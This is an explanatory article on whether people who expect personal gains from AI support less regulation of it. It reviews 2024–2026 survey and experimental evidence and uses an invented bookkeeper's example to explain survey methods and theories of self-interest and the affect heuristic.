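# How expected personal benefits from AI affect public support for regulating it

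## What counts as expecting a benefit, and what counts as supporting regulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to require human intelligence, such as writing, translating or recognising images. Pollsters and political scientists have asked people for some years what they expect from AI and what they want governments to do about it. The answers matter more now that governments are deciding on rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of them study whether people who expect to gain from AI want fewer rules on it.

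"Expecting a benefit" and "supporting regulation" are both vague. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial may have in mind a shorter working day or a richer country, and someone who supports regulation may want published test results or a halt to development. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the survey literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that results depend heavily on sampling, timing and framing (presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out).

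An invented example helps explain both the definitions and the methods. Dana keeps the books for a small firm. She expects AI to take over her data entry and save her five hours a week. Her country's parliament is debating an audit bill that would require outside auditors to test the most capable AI systems before developers may release them.

### Gains to oneself and gains to society

The five hours Dana expects to save are a personal expected benefit, meaning a gain that people think AI will bring to themselves or their household, such as saved time, less tedious work, lower prices or better health. If she also thinks AI will speed up medical research, she expects a societal benefit, meaning a gain to her country or to humanity, whether or not she shares in it. She can expect one without the other. For example, she may look forward to the saved hours and still think the same software will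 put thousands of bookkeepers out of work.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to judge AI's impact over the next 20 years "on society" and then "on you, personally", in otherwise identical wording. In the same weeks, YouGov asked 2,177 US citizens what AI's effects "have been" so far (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026).

| Survey | Impact on | Positive | Negative |
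|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, next 20 years | society | 16% | 40% |
| Pew Research Center, next 20 years | you, personally | 23% | 31% |
| YouGov, effects so far | society | 29% | 44% |
| YouGov, effects so far | your own life | 30% | 26% |

Differences between percentages are in percentage points, so the rise from 16% to 23% is 7 points. In Pew's figures, the share of adults who expected AI to harm society was 24 points larger than the share who expected it to benefit society. For their own lives, the gap was 8 points in the same direction. At least 9% of adults must have expected harm to society but not to themselves, because that is the smallest share the totals allow.

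The gap is even wider for jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Part of that gap may come from the wording, since one question was about predictions and the other was about worries. People's views of how AI affects them and how it affects society can still shift together. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that British adults who had just used ChatGPT for work tasks were more likely to see AI as beneficial both to themselves and to society.

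The table also separates expected gains from gains already experienced. More of YouGov's respondents reported good effects on their own lives than bad ones, whereas more of Pew's respondents expected bad effects on their own future than good ones. This only suggests that people like what AI has done for them and fear what comes next, because the two organisations drew their samples differently and offered different middle options. Pew's survey provides better evidence on its own. Of the 49% of adults who use AI chatbots, 61% said that chatbots help their productivity, or about 30% of all adults. Only 23% of adults expected AI to be good for them over the next 20 years, so some people have felt a gain and still do not expect to benefit overall.

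People who expect benefits from AI may also see serious dangers in it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, therefore measures perceived societal benefits and perceived societal risks separately, with four questions each. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a single seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". On such a scale, a person who sees both great promise and great danger is likely to choose the midpoint, as is someone who sees neither. When they compared respondents who saw high and low risk, they left out the midpoint, which probably excluded many people with strong mixed feelings.

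### From general agreement to a ban

The least specific kind of support is agreement that AI needs regulating. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether "AI requires regulation", and the average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from summer 2026, 68% of US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither question named a specific rule, so Dana could agree with both statements while thinking only of fake videos.

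Safety rules are binding requirements on AI developers, such as testing, standards or audits, that allow development to continue. Dana's audit bill is an example. A slowdown or ban delays or forbids some AI development. The line between the two is not perfectly clear. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of US adults would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That power counts as a safety rule as long as it applies to individual systems that fail a test, but a government that failed every system would effectively be imposing a ban.

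Compensation policy helps people whom AI harms economically, for instance through unemployment benefits or retraining, but does not regulate developers. Support for it can change without a matching change in support for restrictions. Haslberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing it down but not for compensating its victims. People who are optimistic about AI, by contrast, tend to favour retraining and financial help for workers over heavy regulation or bans, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

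Dana could divide her support in this way. The audit bill might delay her software by a few months, which she can accept. She opposes a ban on more powerful systems because she could lose the five hours for good. She favours retraining, but her answer alone wouldn't show why. She may be thinking of her own job, which is self-interest (judging a policy by its effect on one's own life), or of other bookkeepers, which is sociotropic concern (judging it by its effect on others or on society as a whole).

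A person's answer about a ban would also depend on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, and they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and no rules last would count as opposing a ban in the first question and supporting one in the second. In the same poll, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons, which probably raised support for them, so the shifts between pairings are more informative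 than the levels.

All of these are answers that don't commit the respondent to any action. A few researchers look for stronger evidence of support. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and also recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

### Comparisons, experiments and cause

The simplest evidence is a survey comparison. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people in Dana's country about the audit bill. Of the 400 who expect AI to benefit them personally, 60% support it; of the other 600, 70% do. The 10-point gap shows that people who expect a benefit are less likely to support the bill, but not that the expectation lowered their support. The 400 may be less supportive because they are younger or trust technology companies more. Or people who dislike regulation in general may persuade themselves that AI will turn out well.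 The pollster can adjust only for what the survey measured, such as age.

A survey experiment removes this difficulty for one factor at a time. The pollster now randomly splits a new sample of 1,000 people in half. One half reads a paragraph about AI saving office workers five hours a week, the other half reads nothing, and everyone then answers the same question about the bill. Because the split is random, the two halves will on average be alike in age, trust, politics and everything else, measured or not. If their support differs by more than chance would produce, the paragraph caused the difference. Participants can also do an activity instead of reading a paragraph. Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 British adults of working age do three work tasks, encouraging a random half to use ChatGPT and instructing the rest not to.

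The experiment alone cannot show why the paragraph worked. Dana might read about the five hours and think of her free evenings, or she might think of layoffs. Researchers therefore measure expectations as well as policy views. The plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a June 2026 survey experiment, lists separate indexes for personal expectations, redistribution and AI-specific regulation. If a message changes the regulation index but not personal expectations, hope of personal gain is an unlikely explanation. If both change, hope of personal gain is a plausible explanation, although the experiment randomised only the message, not people's expectations.

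In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, or nearly so, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either at people's safety or at technological innovation, came from governments or from technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. This average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, these figures imply that respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

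The experiment randomly varies the proposals, but not Dana's expectations about AI. So when Lundgren and Tallberg compare the choices of people who expect AI to affect them personally in different ways, the comparison has all the weaknesses of a survey comparison, even though it is part of an experiment.

### Margins of error and results that are not significant

In the invented poll, 66% of all 1,000 respondents support the bill. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, which gives a range of 63% to 69%. Margins are usually set at 95% confidence, which means that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. Larger samples have smaller margins. Pew's survey of 5,119 people, for example, had a margin of 1.6 points. A difference between two groups is less certain than a single percentage. The 10-point gap between those who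 expect to gain and the rest has a margin of about 6 points, so its range is 4 to 16 points.

The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling, not slanted wording or careless answers. Careless answers are common. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check, although excluding them hardly changed the results.

Suppose that in the invented experiment 66% support the bill without the paragraph and 63% with it. The effect is a drop of 3 points with a margin of error of about 6, so the range runs from a drop of 9 to a rise of 3. Because that range includes zero, researchers call the result not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the paragraph has no effect, since a drop of 9 points fits the data about as well as a rise of 3. With 5,000 people in each half, the margin would shrink to about 2 and the same 3-point drop would be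 statistically significant, though still small.

Annenberg's figures include a real pair of this kind. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose by 11.8 points (range 6.9 to 16.6). The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points (range −2.1 to 7.2). The press release, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), describes that share as "unchanged", which is common practice but slightly too strong. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the estimated rise was 3.4 points, and the range only just included zero.

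The cutoff for statistical significance is also a convention, usually a p-value of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. In China, Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for safety over innovation of about 1 point, which they did not count as significant because its p-value was 0.072. Without the survey weights, which correct the sample's make-up, the p-value falls below 0.05.

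### The ceiling problem

In Verasight's survey, 89% of US adults supported requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. A message in favour of either rule could therefore raise support by at most 11 points, while a message against it could lower support by up to 89.

If Dana's audit bill had 89% support, a warning about AI's dangers that persuaded a quarter of its opponents would raise support by less than 3 points, while a message about AI's benefits that persuaded a quarter of its supporters to oppose it would lower support by 22. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the warning's effect would be nearly 4 points, so an experiment would often fail to detect it. A researcher might then conclude that only talk of benefits changes people's minds, even though each message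 had persuaded a quarter of the people it could persuade. The 11% who oppose the bill may also be the hardest to persuade.

Researchers can leave more room for support to rise by measuring how strong it is. Only 55% of Verasight's respondents strongly supported disclosure, so a message could raise that share by up to 45 points. Forced choices between two proposals also avoid the ceiling, because half of all the proposals win whatever people think of regulation. But a forced choice can't show whether Dana wants either proposal, so Lundgren and Tallberg also had respondents rate each one. Average ratings were above the midpoint even for proposals with the less popular features.

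## Why might expecting to gain change what people want from regulators?

Dana expects AI to save her five hours a week, and the audit bill might make her wait for the software. There are five explanations of how an expected gain could affect her view of the bill. The most obvious is that it makes her less keen on the bill, but some of the others point towards more support.

The simplest explanation is self-interest: someone who expects to gain from AI may oppose a bill that would delay that gain. The affect heuristic is a less deliberate process, in which people who like a technology tend to think it less dangerous and may then see less need for rules. Political economists often treat policies as a kind of insurance, which people want when they feel at risk and can do without when they expect to gain. Sociotropic concern, meaning concern for society as a whole, could lead people who expect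 to gain to support help for those who lose out. Someone who hopes to rely on AI might also want it audited to protect that gain.

The table gives the direction in which each explanation would change a person's support once that person expects to gain.

| Explanation | Safety rules | Slowdown or ban | Compensation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (avoiding delay) | lower | much lower | little change |
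| Affect heuristic | lower | lower | lower |
| Insurance | lower | lower | lower |
| Sociotropic concern | probably higher | unclear | higher |
| Protection of the gain | higher | lower | little change |

Wanting insurance or to protect the gain is also self-interested in the broad sense, since both motives concern how a policy affects one's own life. So a self-interested public might well want strict safety rules.

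### When is a rule worth the delay?

Suppose Dana backs a rule if the harm it averts exceeds the benefit she loses through delay. She thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause her a loss of 100 units, where a unit can be anything she values, such as a day's pay. The audit bill would halve that chance, reducing her average loss by 1 unit. It would also delay her software long enough for her to lose 10% of the b units of benefit she expects from it. She supports the bill if 0.1 × b is less than 1, that is, if b is below 10.

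For Dana, b is 18. The delay costs her 1.8 units and the bill saves her 1, so she opposes it if she thinks only of herself. If she also counts 1.5 units of averted harm to other people, the bill is worth 2.5 units and she supports it. Her threshold has moved from 10 to 25. In general:

threshold for b = (averted harm to oneself + averted harm to others) ÷ share of the benefit delayed

With the threshold at 25, a message that raised b from 18 to 24 would not change Dana's answer, but one that raised b to 26 would. Only people close to their threshold change sides, so surveys could find a weak link between expected benefits and support for regulation even if everyone reasoned this way.

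A ban that removed the whole 2% chance would avert 5 units of harm, twice as much as the audit, but Dana would lose the entire benefit. Her threshold would be 5 instead of 25. Expected gains should therefore reduce support for bans well before they reduce support for audits.

### Does liking a technology make it seem safer?

Research on the affect heuristic suggests that Dana's estimate of the danger is linked to her hopes, although the calculation so far treats the two as independent. Affect is a good or bad feeling about something, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, sought to explain why people tend to rate the technologies they find most beneficial, such as vaccines and X-rays, as low in risk. This is puzzling because risk and benefit probably tend to rise together among real technologies,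 since societies forbid most things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic had linked these ratings in 1994 to how much people liked a technology overall. Finucane and colleagues proposed that people base their judgements of both risk and benefit on this general feeling.

Another possible explanation was that people calculate, and answer a question about risk by subtracting the benefits first. To make calculation harder, the researchers limited some people's time. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating always falls as the other rises, and 0 that they are unrelated.)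 This supports the idea that people use a shortcut rather than calculating, but the groups were very small. When the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across items, the difference was smaller, −0.45 against −0.33, and only borderline significant.

Their other experiment is closer to what happens when people hear about AI's benefits. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Individual reactions were much less consistent. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of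 all cases, and in 45% of those the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much each text changed people's judgement of whichever it did not mention, risk or benefit, averaged over the three technologies.

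| The text described | Judgement not mentioned | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| high benefits | risk | −0.62 |
| low benefits | risk | −0.14 |
| high risks | benefit | −1.01 |
| low risks | benefit | +0.74 |

Praise for a technology made people think it was safer, but news that it had few benefits did not make them think it was more dangerous. Warnings about risk also lowered people's estimates of the benefits more than praise lowered their estimates of the risk. If the same holds for AI, advertising its benefits would make it seem less dangerous, and debunking the advertisements would not simply reverse the effect.

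The replication shows that information about one judgement changes the other, but it doesn't show that feelings are the reason. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Applying the results to expected personal benefit is also an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments learned of a gain of their own, like Dana's five hours. Participants in the original experiments and the American half of the replication were asked about risks and benefits to society as a whole, and those in the British half were asked about risks and benefits in general.

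The evidence on AI comes from comparing people who hold different views of it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that both experts and laypeople who saw more benefit in AI saw less risk. In both groups, perceived benefits also counted for more than perceived risks in people's overall judgement of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk agree more strongly that it needs regulation and more strongly prefer safety over innovation. Both links, from benefit to risk and from risk to policy, fit the affect heuristic, but people who distrust technology for other reasons would show the same pattern.

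In Dana's calculation, the heuristic would change the estimate of averted harm. Suppose her enthusiasm leads her to halve her estimates of both the chance of the loss, from 2% to 1%, and the harm to others. The bill is then worth 1.25 units to her, and the threshold drops from 25 to 12.5. Her b of 18 is now above the threshold, so she opposes the bill. Her expected benefit counts against the bill twice, once because the bill delays it and once because it makes the bill seem less necessary. Halving assumes a large effect, given changes of less than one point on a ten-point scale. If her estimates fell by a tenth, the threshold would be 22.5 and she would still support the bill.

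### Feeling safe, and worrying about others

Insurance also works through perceived risk, but only risk to oneself. In the standard theory, as Haslberger and colleagues describe it, exposure to new technology makes people feel less secure, and insecure people demand more protection. Someone who expects to gain from AI should then want less protection. If Dana is sure the loss will never hit her, she counts only the 1.5 units of averted harm to others, so her threshold is 15 and she opposes the bill.

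Researchers have tested this theory mostly on compensation policy, with mixed results. In the studies that Haslberger and colleagues review, people whose jobs are at risk from technology tend to favour unemployment benefits and redistribution. They do not consistently favour retraining, and in some studies they favour it less than other people do. Experiments give the theory weaker support. In a series of studies by Zhang, for instance, information about automation changed people's beliefs about it but not the policies they wanted. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's occupation and whether they think AI requires regulation. We would expect a link if people in exposed jobs were seeking protection, but Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about jobs is common in all occupations, which could explain why they found none.

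Haslberger and colleagues contrast the insurance theory with a sociotropic model, in which someone who finds AI useful may conclude that less tech-savvy workers will suffer through no fault of their own, and that the gains are large enough to compensate them. Both models predict that people who try AI will become more supportive of social policy, but for different reasons. Under the insurance theory, people should first become more afraid for their own jobs, whereas under the sociotropic model they can feel secure and still want help for others. The sociotropic model is closer to what the researchers found in their experiment with ChatGPT.

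Self-interest and concern for others are hard to separate completely. Haslberger and colleagues cite research by Rueda and Stegmueller in which rich people in very unequal regions supported redistribution more than rich people elsewhere, because they feared crime. Dana might likewise favour retraining for bookkeepers partly because mass unemployment would make her own town a worse place to live.

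Concern for others does not always lead people to support rules. If Dana believes that the audit would also delay a medical advance, she has to weigh the advance's expected benefit to society against the harm the audit would avert. If the delay deprived other people of 1.5 units of benefit, the two effects would cancel out and her threshold would return to 10.

### Rules that protect the gain

All of this assumes that Dana will get her benefit unless a rule delays it, but she might doubt that. Without audits, her software could leak clients' data or invent figures, and her employer might withdraw it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of withdrawal, which the audit would remove. Without the bill she can expect 95% of b, and with it 90%, because of the delay. The bill then reduces her expected benefit by 5% of b instead of 10%, so even if she ignores other people, her threshold rises from 10 to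 20 and she supports the bill.

If the chance of losing the software were 15%, she could expect 85% of b without the bill and 90% with it. The bill would then increase her expected gain, so the more she hoped for from AI, the more strongly she would support it, and there would be no threshold. Expecting a larger gain increases support for a rule only when the chance of losing the gain without the rule is greater than the share of the gain that the rule delays. This reasoning can't justify a permanent ban, which leaves no gain to protect.

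Finucane and colleagues' nuclear experiment offers a hint that people think this way. Students who read a text about low risks, which credited the industry's safety partly to heavy federal monitoring and regulation, rated nuclear power as more beneficial. But the text also described the low accident rate and the absence of health damage from the Three Mile Island accident, so the mention of regulation may have had no effect. The experiment also tested whether information about safety changes perceived benefits, not whether people who expect more from a technology want more regulation of it.

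### How much does self-interest shape political opinions?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people judge policies by their own stakes in them. Reviews of the American evidence by Citrin and Green in 1990 and by Sears and Funk in 1991 concluded that self-interest usually predicts policy opinions weakly, except when a policy's effects on a person are large, clear and certain. Long-standing commitments such as party loyalty and ideology, called symbolic attitudes, predicted opinions much better. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) found the same for opinions on guaranteed jobs and incomes and on national health insurance in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004.

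Experiments support the exceptions. In *When Self-Interest Matters*, Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001) asked a national sample about Social Security reform, the tax deduction for mortgage interest and health benefits for domestic partners. They randomly varied what respondents were prompted to think about before answering. People followed their self-interest more when their stakes were clear or when they had been prompted to consider their personal costs and benefits. Prompting them to think about society weakened the influence of self-interest but did not remove it. People with little at stake relied more on their values.

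Housing is a case where personal stakes are large and clear. According to *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology*, liberal American homeowners often support redistributive housing policies but are barely more likely than conservative homeowners to accept dense housing in their own communities. Messages about homeowners' own interests reduced support further, and messages about the benefits for low- and middle-income families barely offset that drop.

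A finding of this kind could reflect loyalty to people like oneself rather than self-interest. Haselswerdt (2020), in *Carving Out*, separated the two by using proposals that exempt part of a group. If cuts to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, spare those above a certain age, an exempt person has no personal stake but still belongs to the group that the cuts would hurt. The experiment found that self-interest did affect the views of older Americans whom such cuts would have spared.

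Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, reject the consensus that self-interest has little influence. They argue that researchers made it look weak by defining it narrowly, setting aside ordinary demographic differences and treating group interests as separate. In ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest*, they report that over half of unemployed Americans wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers. They would also count it as self-interest when someone with a job supports the benefits because she might need them one day.

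In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that such comparisons are misleading because they omit standard controls. He would change his mind if adjusting for factors such as ideology shrank the effects of self-interest by less than a quarter, and if those factors had small effects themselves. Whether that test is fair depends on where ideology comes from. If someone dislikes regulation because she has always benefited from new technology, adjusting for ideology removes part of the effect of her self-interest. If she got her views from her parents, failing to adjust for ideology overstates that effect. Weeden and Kurzban think interests are more likely than ideology to be a cause. A single survey can't settle this, and experiments such as Haselswerdt's are more useful because they vary the personal stake itself.

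Researchers often infer people's interests from their occupation or income, but self-interest depends on how people believe a policy will affect them. Gerber (2017) argued that it was premature to rule out economic self-interest in the immigration debate without measuring those beliefs. Similarly, a survey about AI that records a worker's occupation but not their hopes or fears for their job could easily miss the role of self-interest.

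### Are AI's gains large, clear and certain?

Saving five hours a week is a substantial gain, but many people expect less or have no firm expectation. In Pew's survey, 46% of US adults chose neither "positive" nor "negative" to describe AI's impact on them personally, and they probably don't have a clear idea of what they stand to gain or lose.

The effect of a rule on the gain is even harder to see. A homeowner can picture the building that would go up across the street, but an audit of frontier AI applies to only a handful of developers, and Dana would have to guess whether it would delay her bookkeeping software by a week, a year or not at all. She is also unlikely to notice a delay to a product that does not yet exist. So the older research gives little reason to expect hopes of personal gain to greatly reduce support for safety rules. A rule that took away a chatbot Dana already uses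 every day would come much closer to meeting the three conditions.

Expected losses may affect what people want from regulators more than expected gains do. Losing a job is worse than doing without five saved hours, and a worker can easily imagine it. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of expected losses in a survey experiment. They gave people information about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work, and expected it to raise support for regulation most among people whose own type of job it described. The effects were modest on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction, perhaps because they better understood what was at stake for them. This explanation is tentative because the experiment did not randomise knowledge.

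Chong and colleagues' results also suggest that the wording of a survey question can make clear to people how a policy would affect them. If Dana is asked only whether AI companies should submit to audits, she has little reason to think about her software. If she were also told that the audits would delay it by six months, her self-interest would probably affect her answer more.

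## What do people expect AI to do for them?

Estimates of how many Americans expect AI to be good for them on balance range from 18% to 34%. The low figure comes from a Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that 70% of respondents thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of that 70%, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better, which works out at about 30% and 18% of all respondents. The high figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026.

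Two other surveys fall in between. In the Pew report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 whether increased use of AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around 1 April 2026 how AI would affect their own lives.

| Survey | What people judged | Good | Bad |
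|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | whether AI will benefit or harm them personally | 24% | 43% |
| Swartz, February 2026 | change in their lives within five years | 18% | 30% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | effects on their own life | 31% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives | 34% | 53% |

The answer options probably explain some of the spread. Quinnipiac reported only two answers, "more good than harm" and "more harm than good", which means many people with mixed expectations must have chosen one or the other. YouGov also offered "neither positive nor negative", which 28% chose.

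These questions ask people to weigh good against bad, so the answers don't show how many expect some gain. If Dana expects AI to save her five hours a week but fears losing her job, she might well tell Quinnipiac that it will do her more harm than good. The expected time savings could still affect her view of the audit bill.

Only 8% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to have "very positive" effects on their own lives. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. The same share, 31%, expected positive effects on society and on themselves, but 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% on themselves. Americans therefore seem less worried about themselves than about the country, but no more hopeful, perhaps because they think AI will mostly affect other people. Because few expect a large effect on their own lives, self-interest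 is less able to shape their views on regulation.

### Work

Pollsters often ask how AI will affect the number of jobs, and respondents have become more pessimistic. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In the 2026 survey, 5% expected more jobs.

People are less pessimistic about jobs in their own industry than about jobs nationwide. Among YouGov's employed respondents, 41% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry and 11% expected it to increase the number, while 64% of all respondents expected fewer jobs in the United States. Still, many workers worry about their own jobs. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 in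 which 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 36% on a similar YouGov question that also mentioned salary cuts.

There is much less evidence on whether people expect AI to make work less tedious, as Dana hopes. YouGov asked a related question about American workers in general. Only 16% thought AI would increase workers' average job satisfaction, and 41% thought it would decrease it. The 16% would probably be higher if most people expected AI to take over the dullest tasks, although respondents may have been thinking of workers who fear layoffs. For average productivity, 32% expected an increase and 31% a decrease. In a survey by McClain and colleagues, 23% expected AI to have a positive impact on "how people do their jobs" over 20 years.

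None of these three questions is about the respondent's own job. CBS News polled 2,489 adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that some people thought AI could make a job easier, if a job was available.

### Saved time and household bills

People who already use AI report gains, but fairly narrow ones. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots help them be informed, and slightly more said chatbots help their productivity. For creativity, 43% said chatbots help and 22% said they hurt. Only 16% thought chatbots made them happier, while 74% saw no effect. Slightly more users thought chatbots hurt their relationships (15%) than helped them (13%).

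Many people also expect to give up some privacy for convenience. In the same survey, 71% of adults thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. Among the half of adults who don't use chatbots, 54% said worry about their personal information was a major reason. More of them, 60%, said they were not interested, and 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. Most non-users seem to see little to gain, so teaching them to use chatbots might not change their minds.

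Household utility costs, such as electricity and water bills, are the area Annenberg asked about that comes closest to people's own budgets. Only 14% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on these costs over the next ten years, while 38% expected a negative one and 26% were not sure. Respondents may have been thinking of data centres, since communities have worried about their effect on energy costs. The answers don't show whether people expect AI to make other goods and services cheaper.

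### Why does medicine stand out?

Annenberg's respondents were far more hopeful about medical research than about anything else on the list. The table shows the percentages who expected a positive or negative impact over the next ten years.

| Area | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government effectiveness and efficiency | 24% | 31% |
| Movies, music and other creative arts | 22% | 43% |
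| The overall US economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Relations between the United States and China | 5% | 43% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar contrast in a September 2026 poll. Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it may take jobs, and overall they are more pessimistic than optimistic.

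One likely reason is that hardly anyone loses when medical research produces a new drug, whereas AI might put musicians out of work or raise electricity bills. Democrats and Republicans are also about equally hopeful about medical research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures, 56% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive impact on it, whereas only 13% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans expected AI to help the economy.

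People may also picture AI as an assistant in medicine, with doctors and scientists still in charge. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes the published version of the *Perception Gaps* study, in which Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rate scenarios for the next decade. Both groups generally approved of supportive systems such as health monitors, and took a positive view of AI carrying out medical diagnoses. They saw more danger in systems that make political or military decisions on their own.

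According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide matters such as hiring, parole or medical priority without human supervision.

The wording of Annenberg's question probably helped too, because "discoveries" are good almost by definition. People are less enthusiastic when pollsters ask about treatment. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 44% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's headline findings, Americans saw benefits for medical advances in April 2025 but were divided about AI's impact on health care in March 2026. When YouGov asked how well AI diagnoses medical conditions today, 22% thought it did better than professionals and 38% thought it did worse. For a decade from now, 31% thought it would do better and 34% thought it would do worse.

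### Is hope for medical research a personal expectation?

Hope that AI will advance medical research counts as an expectation of personal benefit only if people think the research will help them or their household. Suppose Dana is certain that AI will lead to a cure for some disease. She thinks she has a 10% chance of getting the disease, a 50% chance that the cure will arrive in time, and a 60% chance that she could then get the treatment. By her estimates, her chance of benefiting is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. It would be much higher if she were already ill, or if she counted her family and other diseases.

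Surveys suggest that many people expect AI to improve medicine but don't expect it to be good for them on balance. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 44% of adults expected AI to improve medical care but only 24% expected to benefit personally, so at least 20% expected better medical care without expecting to benefit personally. Some of these people may expect better care for themselves but think that losing a job would outweigh it. Others may not have been thinking of their own health.

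The difference between men and women is another reason to doubt that the hope is mainly personal. In the same survey, 54% of men but 34% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care. Women have as much to gain from better care as men do, so personal benefit can't easily explain the 20-point gap. Men are more positive about AI in many areas, and their answers about medicine may partly reflect that general attitude, as the affect heuristic would predict.

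Some people already use AI for ordinary health questions. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all adults, said they used chatbots to get medical advice, and about as many used them for diet and fitness information. These people can judge from experience whether AI helps them, and a rule limiting what chatbots may say about symptoms would take away something they already use.

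### Age, experience and country

Young adults used to be less pessimistic about jobs than older people, but the gap has narrowed. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Among those aged 45 to 59, it rose from 75% to 84%. Over the same year, the share of young adults who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In March 2026, Quinnipiac reported that Generation Z, which includes most people in their twenties, was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. The two pollsters used different age groups, so it is unclear whether young adults are now more pessimistic than older people.

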